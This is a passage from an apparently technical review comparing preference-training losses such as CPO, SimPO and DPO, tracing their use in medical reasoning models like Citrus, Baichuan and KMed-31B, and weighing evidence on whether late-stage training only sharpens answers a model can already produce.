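| None beyond the original ALMA | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 84.74 | 82.42 |
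| CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |

Neither SFT nor DPO helped much alone, but combining a contrastive term with the likelihood term clearly improved translation from English. GPT-4 scored 83.83 in that direction. Some of the chosen translations came from GPT-4, but imitation of a stronger model cannot explain the gain, since SFT on the same translations did not improve translation from English. Most of CPO's advantage over DPO came from the likelihood term. Removing the reference model added one more point when translating from English and nothing when translating into English.

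The same quality models selected the pairs and graded the results, which could have inflated the scores. But human raters also preferred the CPO model's translations from Chinese, rating them 5.16 out of 6 on average, against 4.86 for the original model's. The kind of wrong answer also mattered. The score for translations from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13 when the researchers replaced the natural rejected translations with ones made by randomly deleting and swapping words in the chosen translations. This supports pairing a sound gout trace with the losartan trace that nearly succeeded rather than with a hopeless one.

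Here CPO means Contrastive Preference Optimization. The abbreviation also stands for Chain of Preference Optimization, a different method that takes preferred and rejected reasoning steps from a tree search and trains on them with DPO.

### SimPO's average and margin

Meng and colleagues object to the reference model because it makes DPO's reward differ from what the model uses to generate text, a separate concern from the computation it requires. DPO rewards an answer for becoming more likely than it was under the reference model, but the trained model generates text from its current probabilities alone. Among training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by its own reward, they found that in almost half, the model still gave the rejected answer a higher average log-probability per token than the chosen one.

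Their remedy is to use that average as the reward:

$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log P_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. They argue that the average is close to what guides generation. The match is loose for sampled answers, since a program that draws one token at a time never computes an average, but the average does remove the penalty that a sum places on long answers. With a sum, a long chosen answer can overtake a short rejected one only if training inflates the probabilities of its tokens.

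The second change is a margin, γ. In plain Bradley–Terry training, the loss for a pair starts to level off once the chosen answer is ahead. SimPO subtracts γ from the lead, so the push stays strong until the chosen answer leads by about that amount:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y^+|} \log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|} \log P_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

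Meng and colleagues rearrange DPO's loss to show that it also contains a margin. This margin equals β times the amount by which the reference model already favoured the chosen answer over the rejected one, so it differs from pair to pair and can be negative. SimPO replaces it with one constant for all pairs.

Averaging mattered more than adding the margin. On a chat benchmark, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with SimPO won 21.5% of comparisons. Without the margin it won 16.8%, and with sums instead of averages it won 11.9% and wrote long, repetitive answers.

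### One pair under three losses

Suppose the chosen answer is a sound gout trace of 200 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.40, and the rejected answer is the losartan trace, with 100 tokens averaging −0.50. The chosen trace has the higher average, but its total log-probability is −80, against −50 for the rejected trace, so ranking by the total would put the rejected trace first.

| Loss | Lead of the chosen answer, scaled by β and less any margin | Value |
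|---|---|---|
| DPO, at the start of training | 0 | 0.69 |
| CPO's preference term, β = 0.1 | 0.1 × (−80 + 50) = −3 | 3.05 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 2 × (−0.40 + 0.50) − 1 = −0.8 | 1.17 |

CPO scores this pair as badly misranked only because the sound trace is longer. This matters for reasoning, where careful traces are often longer than careless ones. With the losartan trace unchanged, the sound trace's average log-probability would have to rise from −0.40 to −0.25 per token for the two scores to be equal. SimPO already ranks the sound trace higher, but the averages would have to differ by γ/β = 0.5 to meet the margin. With the sound trace unchanged, the probability of a typical token in the losartan trace would have to fall from about 0.61 to about 0.41.

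CPO's full loss on this pair is about 83, because the likelihood term adds 80. The likelihood term also dominates the gradient, which matters more than the size of the loss. It pushes the probability of the sound trace up more than ten times as hard as the preference term does, and only the much weaker preference term pushes the probability of the losartan trace down. With these numbers, CPO is mostly SFT with a mild penalty on wrong answers. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) similarly reports that adding a likelihood term to DPO makes training sensitive to its settings, and that the likelihood term often dominates.

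### How the chosen answer can become less likely

A preference loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so it can fall while both answers become less likely. Suppose training lowers the sound trace's total log-probability from −80 to −90 and the losartan trace's from −50 to −85. CPO's preference term drops from 3.05 to 0.97 and SimPO's loss drops from 1.17 to 0.80, even though the sound trace is now about 22,000 times less likely. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which may be right or wrong.

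This can easily happen to reasoning traces, because a correct and an incorrect trace often use the same phrases, facts and intermediate steps. Making the steps of the losartan trace less likely also makes similar steps in the sound one less likely. SimPO adds another effect when the two answers differ in length. If both traces open with the same 50 tokens, the upward and downward pushes on those tokens cancel exactly under DPO or CPO's preference term. SimPO divides each push by the length of its answer. The rejected trace here is half as long as the preferred one, so the downward push is twice as strong as the upward one and the opening becomes less likely. If the rejected answer were the longer one, the opening would become more likely.

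Meng and colleagues found that raising the margin, γ, increased the share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly, but lowered the average log-probability of the chosen answers. As γ rose, the quality of the model's answers first improved and then declined.

The likelihood term counters this by penalising any fall in the chosen answer's log-probability. In the example, the sound trace loses 10 points of log-probability, so CPO's likelihood term rises by 10. This far outweighs the drop of 2.1 in the preference term, and the full loss goes up. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025) proposes another possible remedy, a changed margin term intended to limit both falling probabilities and length bias. It still uses average log-probabilities and no reference model.

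### The first evidence on reasoning

Pang and colleagues gave this view its first substantial support on reasoning tasks. Earlier preference methods had improved chat but done little for reasoning, and sometimes harmed it. The researchers sampled 30 solutions from Llama-2-70B-Chat, a general chat model, for each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems. They paired correct solutions with incorrect ones, up to ten pairs per problem, and trained on the DPO loss plus a likelihood term divided by the length of the answer. They then sampled new solutions from the resulting model and repeated the process, using the previous model as the reference each time.

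The comparison is fairest after one round, because every method started that round from the same model. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems).

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
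| DPO | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, one round | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |
| DPO with the likelihood term, final round | 81.6% | 86.7% | 20.8% |

Training on the wrong solutions as well raised accuracy on GSM8K about eight points above SFT on the correct ones alone, but the advantage on MATH was less than one point. The last row shows results after four rounds on GSM8K and three on the other tests. The researchers ran SFT for fewer rounds, so that row exaggerates the benefit of wrong answers over repeated RFT. Repeating the training helped more than adding data. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised GSM8K accuracy to 74.8%, while a second round with fresh samples raised it to 78.0%.

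The log-probabilities changed as supporters of the likelihood term would expect. On GSM8K, plain DPO made the chosen solutions less likely, especially when the starting model had already had SFT on them. With the likelihood term, the chosen solutions became more likely and the rejected ones less likely. This is a little surprising, because dividing the term by length means that its upward push on a 200-token solution would start at only a tenth of DPO's. But DPO's push fades once a pair is well separated, and its upward and downward parts largely cancel on the text that the two solutions share. The likelihood term's push doesn't fade or cancel in these ways, which may be why a small amount was enough.

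The later paper *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) applies a similar repeated procedure to models that solve mathematics problems over several turns, but reports that adding the likelihood term made accuracy worse. It suggests that the term helps mainly when the starting model has had too little SFT. Its own models had been through three passes of SFT, while Pang and colleagues began with a chat model. By this account, the likelihood term helps partly by providing SFT that the model still needed. Most specialist models have already had extensive SFT on reasoning traces, so they may gain less from the term than Llama-2 did.

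Since all these runs used a reference model, they support training on wrong answers and say little about whether the reference model can go.

### SimPO's results on chat and their price

The evidence for dropping the reference model came from chat benchmarks. Meng and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write five answers to each prompt in a general dataset, used a small reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained on the pairs with SimPO and eight other methods. They tested the results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, where another language model judges the answers against those of a version of GPT-4. The AlpacaEval figures below correct for the judge's preference for long answers.

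| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 26.0% | 22.3% | 68.7% |
| DPO | 40.3% | 32.6% | 49.8% |
| CPO | 28.9% | 28.8% | 67.4% |
| SimPO | 44.7% | 33.8% | 50.7% |

As of 2024, SimPO's results were strong for a method with no reference model. It beat DPO by 4.4 points and CPO by nearly 16 on AlpacaEval 2, although its lead over DPO on Arena-Hard was within the margin of error. The advantage depended partly on the data. When the researchers chose the pairs with a better reward model, SimPO and DPO had equal raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and SimPO led only after the correction for length.

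The last column matters more for specialist reasoning. SimPO and DPO both lowered the model's score on grade-school mathematics by 18 or 19 points, while CPO, which has a likelihood term, lowered it by about one. The training pairs were general chat answers ranked by a reward model, so this does not show that SimPO would harm mathematics if the pairs came from checked solutions. A high learning rate also caused some of the drop. Still, a loss that improves chat can substantially reduce reasoning ability.

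### Combining the two

CPO-SimPO adds CPO's likelihood term to the SimPO loss, with a weight α:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO-SimPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} - \alpha\,\ell_\theta(y^+ \mid x)$$

Here ℓ is the log-probability of the chosen answer, either summed or averaged over its tokens. The combination is meant to keep SimPO's fair treatment of long answers and CPO's protection of the chosen answer. CPO's first author, Haoran Xu, released a model trained this way, *Llama 3 Instruct 8B CPO SimPO*, and the medical model Citrus finished its training with the same combination. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a library of training methods, says the combination makes training more stable and improves performance.

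When Meng and colleagues added an SFT loss to SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K accuracy rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, recovering most of what SimPO had lost, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 53.7% to 41.4%. A developer who cares more about correct answers than pleasant conversation might accept that trade-off. The training data were again chat answers, so the experiment shows that the SFT loss can protect existing ability, but not whether CPO-SimPO improves reasoning more than RFT does.

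Whether ℓ is a sum or an average over tokens changes the method. For the sound gout trace of 200 tokens at α = 1, an averaged likelihood term pushes the trace up about 0.7 times as hard as SimPO does, so both parts of the loss affect training. A summed term pushes about 145 times as hard, so the wrong answer has little effect. Xu and colleagues use a sum in CPO, as do Meng and colleagues in their formula for SimPO with an SFT loss. Hugging Face says that the likelihood loss reported by its library is a mean, but doesn't specify whether it is taken over tokens or over answers. A published value of α therefore means little unless the developers also state how they normalised the likelihood term. Two teams could both report CPO-SimPO with α = 1 while one was training mostly on the contrast between answers and the other was, in effect, doing RFT.

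## Medical models that finish training on right and wrong answers

The clearest example of CPO-SimPO applied to a specialist model is Citrus, a medical model that the Chinese company JD Health released in February 2025. Its developers, Wang and colleagues, found that the last stage raised accuracy on a medical exam from 84.1% to 88.9%. That is a large gain for about 50,000 preference pairs. But they did not train on the correct answers alone, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the wrong answers in those pairs.

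### From web text to reasoning traces

Wang and colleagues built two versions of Citrus, one from Llama-3.1-70B and one from Qwen2.5-72B, in five stages.

| Stage | Training data |
|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 287 billion tokens of web text, 73 billion of medical guidelines and literature, 4.6 billion of medical textbooks |
| First SFT stage | 7 million basic instructions |
| Second SFT stage | 1.4 million harder instructions |
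| Third SFT stage | 60,000 medical reasoning traces |
| CPO-SimPO | About 50,000 preference pairs |

The first row adds up to about 365 billion tokens, but elsewhere in the paper Wang and colleagues give a total of about 200 billion.

The 60,000 reasoning traces came from an exchange between two language models. One proposed a step of reasoning about a medical question, and the other, which was given the correct answer, assessed the step and suggested a better direction without revealing the answer. A language model then rewrote the exchange as a single train of thought. The third-stage traces averaged 656 tokens. Like the hints that Zelikman and colleagues gave their model, this method can produce a trace that reaches the right answer through reasoning that only makes sense in hindsight.

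The questions came from collections such as MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Wang and colleagues removed the answer options, so the model had to name a diagnosis or a drug instead of eliminating alternatives. They also tested three general models on the original multiple-choice versions, then kept all the hard questions and only a small share of those the models answered correctly.

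### Twenty answers to each question

For the last stage, Wang and colleagues took the best checkpoint from the third SFT stage and had it answer each open-ended question 20 times at a temperature of 1.2. An answer counted as correct if it matched the correct option in the original exam question. They kept only the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. If the model gets a question right 90% of the time, 20 samples have an 88% chance of including both, compared with 57% for eight samples. The high temperature adds variety but also produces mistakes that the model would rarely make in ordinary use.

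Wang and colleagues then used GPT-4o to score the reasoning and conclusion of each answer. They used the highest-scoring correct answer as the chosen one. Where several incorrect answers gave the same wrong option, they kept the lowest-scoring one.

Applied to the eight gout answers, these rules would choose one of the two sound traces, since GPT-4o would probably mark down the trace with the false mechanism. They would reject one losartan trace, one amlodipine trace and the doxazosin trace, which allows three pairs from a single question. The 50,000 pairs may therefore come from far fewer than 50,000 questions. Of the two losartan traces, the rules would keep the worse one for these pairs and discard the one that diagnosed gout and went wrong only near the end. In chemistry, Aneesh and colleagues instead chose near misses, which can teach a model more about the small errors that spoil an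 otherwise good trace.

### The settings and what they imply

Wang and colleagues call the last stage reinforcement learning, but it is offline. They made three passes over the pairs in batches of 16, with α = 0.05, β = 10 and γ = 5.4. That comes to about 9,400 updates, compared with a few hundred in the third SFT stage, although each update was smaller. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for Qwen and 3 × 10⁻⁷ for Llama, which was harder to control at the higher rate.

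They describe SimPO as quite sensitive to the learning rate, and say that they added CPO's likelihood term to make training more stable. (Their citation for CPO is to the Crested Porcupine Optimizer, an unrelated search algorithm, but their description fits Contrastive Preference Optimization.) Their remark is useful practical advice, but they report no learning-rate sweep or run without the likelihood term to support it.

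These settings put SimPO's margin at γ/β = 0.54 per token, which a pair meets when a typical token in the chosen answer is about 1.7 times as probable as one in the rejected answer. The effect of α is harder to work out because Wang and colleagues do not give a formula for the likelihood term. If the term is an average over tokens, its push on the chosen answer starts at about one two-hundredth of SimPO's, and the two become equal only when the answers' average log-probabilities per token differ by about 1.07. Citrus would then be an almost pure test of SimPO, and the likelihood term could have done little to stabilise early training. If the term is a sum, its push on a 656-token trace starts at more than three times SimPO's, and the last stage is mostly SFT on the correct answers that GPT-4o rated best.

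### How much the last stage added

Wang and colleagues tested the Llama version on MedQA after each stage, with different amounts of data.

| Training | MedQA accuracy |
|---|---|
| First two SFT stages | 77.06% |
| Third SFT stage, 20,000 traces | 83.12% |
| Third SFT stage, 60,000 traces | 84.13% |
| Third SFT stage, 130,000 traces | 83.74% |
| CPO-SimPO, 17,000 medical pairs | 87.82% |
| CPO-SimPO, 45,000 medical pairs | 87.20% |
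| CPO-SimPO, 45,000 medical and 5,000 non-medical pairs | 88.92% |

The rise from 84.13% to 88.92% on MedQA's 1,273 test questions is 61 more correct answers, too many to be due to chance. Training on 17,000 pairs already produced most of the gain.

The differences among the last three rows are much less certain. Adding 28,000 easier pairs to the 17,000 from the hardest questions lowered the number of correct answers by eight, and then adding 5,000 non-medical pairs raised it by 22. If the scores were independent, the standard error of such a difference would be about 16 questions. Every version answered the same questions, so a paired test could be more precise, but Wang and colleagues do not report one. They explain the gain by saying that questions from other sciences help to balance the model's specialist and general reasoning. This is plausible, but the gain might be noise.

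They also call MedQA the "North star" of their training procedure, from the base model to the final one. Developers who choose among data mixtures by test score will tend to pick one whose score was slightly raised by luck. Because questions of the same kind seeded the training data, the gain is on the kind of task the model was trained for and may overstate how much better it reasons about patients.

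The most important missing comparison is with RFT, which here would mean running SFT on the chosen answers from the same pairs. Those answers are correct, come from the model itself and were approved by GPT-4o, so training on them might have helped even without the wrong answers. The table shows that more SFT did not improve accuracy when the number of third-stage traces rose from 60,000 to 130,000. But other models had written those traces with access to the correct answer, and SFT on the model's own answers might have worked better.

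Wang and colleagues did not try DPO or online reinforcement learning on the same questions either, although they say their methods are more stable and efficient than traditional online ones. Outside researchers would struggle to run these comparisons because Wang and colleagues list the two finished models, 20,000 of the SFT traces and a new test set on the project page, but not the preference pairs.

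### Hospital cases and harder exams

The new test set, JMED, is meant to be closer to clinical practice. Its 1,000 questions are based on anonymised consultations at JD Health's internet hospital. The model DeepSeek-R1 turned the records into questions with 21 possible answers each, and physicians from 15 departments reviewed the questions. MMLU-Pro is a general exam with ten options per question, and two of its subjects are health and biology. The table compares the Llama version of Citrus with four other models of about the same size.

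| Model | MedQA | JMED | MMLU-Pro health | MMLU-Pro biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 77.2% | 55.9% | 64.7% | 79.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 74.6% | 66.7% | 66.5% | 83.4% |
| Llama-70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 87.0% | 57.1% | 72.9% | 84.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-70B | 83.5% | – | 71.6% | 83.8% |
| Citrus (Llama) | 88.9% | 68.4% | 67.5% | 83.3% |

Citrus's lead on MedQA does not carry over consistently to other benchmarks. It is 14 points ahead of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on MedQA, but only 1.7 points ahead on JMED, which is within the margin of error, and about level on MMLU-Pro. It beats the distilled Llama by two points on MedQA and 11 on JMED, but trails it by five on MMLU-Pro health. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model that finished training with online reinforcement learning, also beats Citrus on MMLU-Pro health, by four points. Citrus and HuatuoGPT-o1 had different training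 data, so this is not a fair comparison of their last training stages.

The JMED result is encouraging because Citrus scored 12.5 points higher than Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on cases that look less like exam questions. However, JD Health built both the model and the test, and Citrus's continued pretraining included several large Chinese collections, which may have helped with cases from a Chinese hospital. DeepSeek-R1, which had written the questions, got the highest score on JMED, 75.1%. Wang and colleagues tested only the finished model on JMED and MMLU-Pro, so it is unclear whether CPO-SimPO improved these scores beyond what the earlier stages achieved.

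Later work supports this caution about exam scores. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested a range of medical models on questions they had drawn from hospital data, and found a large gap between accuracy on exams and on real clinical decisions.

### A Japanese model that keeps the reference model

Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, released a medical model two months after Citrus. Like Citrus, it learned from right and wrong answers, but its training kept the reference model. *Stabilizing Reasoning in Medical LLMs with Continued Pretraining and Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Kawakami, Suzuki and Iwasawa, 2025) aimed to stop models from losing accuracy when they explain their reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B's score on the Japanese medical licensing exam fell from 80.2% to 71.0% when it was asked to explain its reasoning before answering, so a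 doctor who wanted to check the reasoning would get worse answers.

Kawakami and colleagues first continued the model's pretraining on Japanese medical texts, including explanations of exam questions up to 2017. Then they had the model explain and answer those questions. They ranked a verified explanation first, then the model's own explanations that reached the correct answer, then those that reached a wrong one. Each question could therefore supply pairs in which both answers were correct but one had better reasoning. They trained for one pass on the loss that Pang and colleagues had used for mathematics, DPO plus a likelihood term, and gave the likelihood term a weight of 10. With Pang and colleagues' β and normalisation, the likelihood term would at first push the model towards a 200-token explanation about as strongly as DPO would. To save memory, Kawakami and colleagues trained a small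 set of added parameters on top of a compressed model, so this stage needed only two GPUs.

The test covered the exams from 2018 to 2022. The figures are shares of the available points.

| Training | Answer only | Explanation, then answer |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen2.5-72B | 80.2% | 71.0% |
| DPO with the likelihood term | 83.8% | 80.7% |
| Continued pretraining | 86.7% | 83.4% |
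| Continued pretraining, then DPO | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| Continued pretraining, then DPO with the likelihood term | 86.8% | 86.8% |

After continued pretraining, the preference stage added almost nothing when the model answered directly. Without this stage, having the model explain its answers lowered its score by 3.4 points. The preference stage recovered the full loss, and the likelihood term accounted for two of those points. The stage seems to have improved reliability more than knowledge, because the model could already reach these scores without an explanation.

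This experiment tests the likelihood term better than Citrus does, since Kawakami and colleagues ran DPO with and without the term. However, they did not run SFT on the preferred explanations alone. There is some reason to think that SFT would have corrected much of the fault, because they started from the base version of Qwen, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version did not have the fault, scoring 80.2% without explanations and 82.2% with them. This fits the suggestion in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* that the likelihood term helps most when a model has had too little SFT.

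Verified explanations are likely to differ from the model's own in length and style, so the model can lower its loss on the ranking by copying the verified style without reasoning any better. On Japanese translations of four other medical tests, the preference stage raised the average score only from 71.0% to 71.6%.

### Preference pairs as a middle stage

Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, put preference training before the last stage. Its 14-billion-parameter medical model from early 2025, Baichuan-M1, was trained from scratch on data that included 20 trillion tokens of general text, more than 50 times the amount used in Citrus's continued pretraining. SFT was followed by token-level DPO, which limits how far the model may move from the reference model at each token, whereas ordinary DPO compares only whole answers. The last stage was Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an online reinforcement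 learning method that changes the model in small steps. According to Ren and colleagues, the rewards came partly from fixed rules and partly from another model.

In this design, the pairs give the online stage a better model to start from. They do not have to correct every fault, because the online stage can deal with errors that appear only after the pairs have become outdated. Citrus had no later stage that could do this.

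The next model in the series, *Baichuan-M2* (2025), used online training throughout its reinforcement learning. Its three phases rewarded correct answers, then well-structured medical responses, then good conduct over several turns of conversation. The developers removed the penalty for moving away from a reference model, partly because it limited the reward and partly to save computation. They also normalised the loss by length. Meng and colleagues had made similar arguments for SimPO, so two of its main ideas reached medical models through online training instead.

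### How medical models of 2026 finish

By 2026 the largest efforts had mostly moved to online reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues, who surveyed the field in April, name five medical models that learned from preference pairs and about twice as many that learned from explicit rewards. Citrus is their only example of CPO or SimPO.

The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (November 2026), from the South Korean internet company NAVER, gives the most detailed recent account. The team started from Gemma-4-31B-IT, a general model, and trained separate specialists for open-ended questions, multiple-choice questions, diagnosis and conversations with patients or clinicians. All of them learned online with a variant of GRPO, so the training still used wrong answers without anyone building preference pairs. Some of the data preparation closely resembles that of Citrus. The team removed the options from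 MedQA questions. It also filtered another exam collection, dropping every question that would yield no preference pair because the starting model got it right in all or none of ten attempts.

The KMed team then merged the specialists through on-policy distillation, which the OneRec Team had also tried. A token's score depends on how much more probable the specialist makes it than the pretrained version of Gemma does. The method therefore depends on a frozen comparison model, whereas Baichuan had dropped one only a year earlier to save computation. The KMed team had also tried training one model on all the tasks at once. That model achieved most of the specialists' gains on conversations but lost about three points on MedXpertQA, a set of difficult exam questions, whereas the merged model improved on both.

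KMed-31B's results also suggest that a last training stage can now add little to exam scores. Before the KMed team's medical training, the general Gemma model, which has less than half of Citrus's parameters, scored 93.1% on MedQA without writing out its reasoning. The training raised that to 94.4%. With reasoning, the score did not change. On HealthBench Hard, where a language model grades replies in health conversations against criteria written by physicians, the reasoning version's score rose from 23.8 to 51.5. Longer replies tend to meet more of the criteria, and these scores are not corrected for length. Still, the gain came on a task with no answer key, where samples cannot be sorted into right and wrong. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* cites *Baichuan-M3* (2026) among earlier attempts to stop medical tasks from interfering with one another by adjusting the data mixture or merging specialists.

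Smaller teams use online training too. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes models of 4 and 9 billion parameters that learned from clinical guidelines, first through SFT and then through one pass of GRPO on 4,963 questions. SFT for the larger model took about 16 hours on eight consumer graphics cards. *MedCalc-R1* (2026), on medical calculations, also uses SFT to teach the format and basic knowledge, then GRPO to reward precise and safe answers.

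The 2026 models that kept offline preference training used DPO with a reference model. *DongYuan* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter system for digestive disorders that combines Chinese and Western medicine. Its developers ran SFT, then DPO on the preferences of clinical experts. Preference pairs suit this task because an expert can say which of two treatment plans is better even when no program can check either.

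*Gaokerena* (2026), a paper on a family of small Persian medical models, describes DPO on about 11,000 preference pairs. Some pairs combine a faulty answer from the 8-billion-parameter student with a preferred reasoning trace from a much stronger DeepSeek model, and others came from a loop in which the student corrected its own errors. Training on the first kind is partly distillation, because the student learns to imitate the stronger model as well as to avoid its own mistakes. Across the dataset, preferred answers average about 180 tokens and rejected ones about 230, so a student could learn to prefer short answers without learning any medicine.

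## The case that late training only makes known answers more reliable

The preference stage of the Japanese medical model recovered accuracy that the model had lost when it explained its answers, but added almost nothing when it answered directly. Skeptics of the last stage would expect this. They argue that a model can train only on answers it has sampled, so the last stage makes answers it can already produce more probable and gives it few new ones. The chemistry study by Aneesh and colleagues is the closest test of this argument in a specialist model, but the argument was first made about general models.

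### Sharpening

The standard term for this effect is sharpening, introduced by Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They ask why a model that trains on its own output without outside feedback often improves, even though it receives no new information. Their explanation is that models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. Finding the most probable answer among all possible token sequences is computationally intractable in the worst case, but computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Developers can therefore sample many answers, keep the one the model scores highest, and train the model to give that answer on the first attempt.

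In the simplest version the score is the log-probability of the whole answer. A sharpened model puts at least 1−δ of its probability on the highest-scoring answer, for all but a share ε of questions. Developers can get there with SFT on the best of N samples, which is RFT with the model's own score in place of a verifier. They can also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning or in a loss similar to DPO, for which the ideal result is

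$$P^*(y \mid x) \propto P_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

where P_base is the model before sharpening. Raising probabilities to a power above one widens the lead of whichever answer is already ahead. Suppose the four options were the only possible answers to the gout question, with hydrochlorothiazide at 37.5%, losartan and amlodipine at 25% each, and doxazosin at 12.5%. At β = 1 hydrochlorothiazide rises to 50%, and at β = 0.1 to 98%. Had losartan been the most frequent answer, the same formula would have made the model almost certain of losartan.

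A verifier removes that danger, because RFT keeps a correct answer even when most samples disagree with it. The answer key provides information that the model lacked, so the theory of sharpening does not apply exactly to RFT, but the need for coverage still does. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed is proportional to the average of 1/P_base(y*|x), where y* is the answer to be reinforced. A question on which that answer has a probability of 37.5% contributes 2.7 to the average, and one on which it has a probability of 0.01% contributes 10,000. Even with a verifier, a correct answer that never appears among the samples cannot enter the training data. Under further assumptions, online methods that deliberately explore unlikely answers can escape this limit.

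Sharpening also works in practice, at least on some tasks. The researchers drew 50 answers to each problem from Phi-3.5-Mini, a small general model, and trained it on the most probable ones without using an answer key. Its accuracy was 19% higher on competition mathematics, and 2% higher on grade-school problems, than that of the original model when it always chose the most likely token. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they slightly overstate the gains.

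### What hundreds of attempts show

If training only makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, the original model should catch up when given enough attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using models trained with online reinforcement learning and a verifier. The trained models did better on a single attempt at mathematics, programming and visual reasoning problems, but the starting models caught up and then overtook them, usually within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about nine points at pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. In one of the researchers' own runs, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while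 pass@256 fell.

Two questions can produce such a crossing. Suppose a model answers the first correctly 10% of the time and the second 1%, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 30%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the loss to questions like the second, explaining that training can settle on a wrong answer before a rare correct one has appeared among the samples.

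Yue and colleagues also found that the starting model could solve nearly all the competition problems that the trained model could. In a comparison on only two problems, the starting model assigned the trained model's answers about the same probability per token as its own most likely answers. By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model distilled on traces from DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every number of attempts. On this account, a specialist model acquires new abilities when it learns from a teacher, and later training on its own answers only makes those abilities easier to use.

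### Lucky answers and overtraining

The main reply is that pass@k counts lucky answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted a problem as solved only if at least one sample had both a correct answer and correct reasoning, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning scored higher than its starting model at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time, which makes ordinary pass@1024 a poor measure of reasoning on these problems.

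Wen and colleagues' reply covers only part of the evidence. They found no clear advantage for the trained models on two easier mathematics sets and none on Minerva. The judge may also have favoured the trained model's style, although they ran it several times on each trace and checked some of its verdicts by hand. The starting models also overtook the trained ones on programming problems, where a lucky guess is nearly impossible because a program has to pass a set of tests.

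Another reply is that pass@256 falls because of the choice of training questions. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that a model with a success rate of one in eight on a question is practically certain to solve it within 256 attempts, so more training on that question cannot raise pass@256 but can still make the model's answers less varied. In their run, continuing from the fifth to the twentieth pass through the data raised average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they updated the model only on questions it had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 on the hard benchmarks rose above that of the starting model.

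This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can extend what a model can solve. It is much weaker evidence that RFT and preference training can do the same, because both methods skip questions with eight wrong answers, and those are the questions that produced the gain. The case for sharpening is therefore stronger for the offline last stage than for online training, where researchers have mostly debated it.

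Sharpening does not always reduce the range of problems a model can solve. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through reinforcement learning on grade-school mathematics. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. The second rise is only about three of the 128 problems used to measure pass@256, so it shows little more than that coverage held steady.

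### The same test on offline training

RFT shows a similar pattern in *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), which compares it with reinforcement learning. Three versions of RFT, each trained on different questions, raised the average accuracy of a sampled answer from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, and pass@8 from 80.3% to between 83% and 85%. Pass@64 fell from 98.0% to between 94% and 96%. That drop is only two to four problems out of 100, but the gain of about ten points at one attempt had clearly vanished by the sixty-fourth. In a control run, reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of an answer, whether or not it was correct, reached an average accuracy of 60.3%, higher than any version of RFT. Part of what looks like better reasoning may therefore just be the model learning to present its answers properly.

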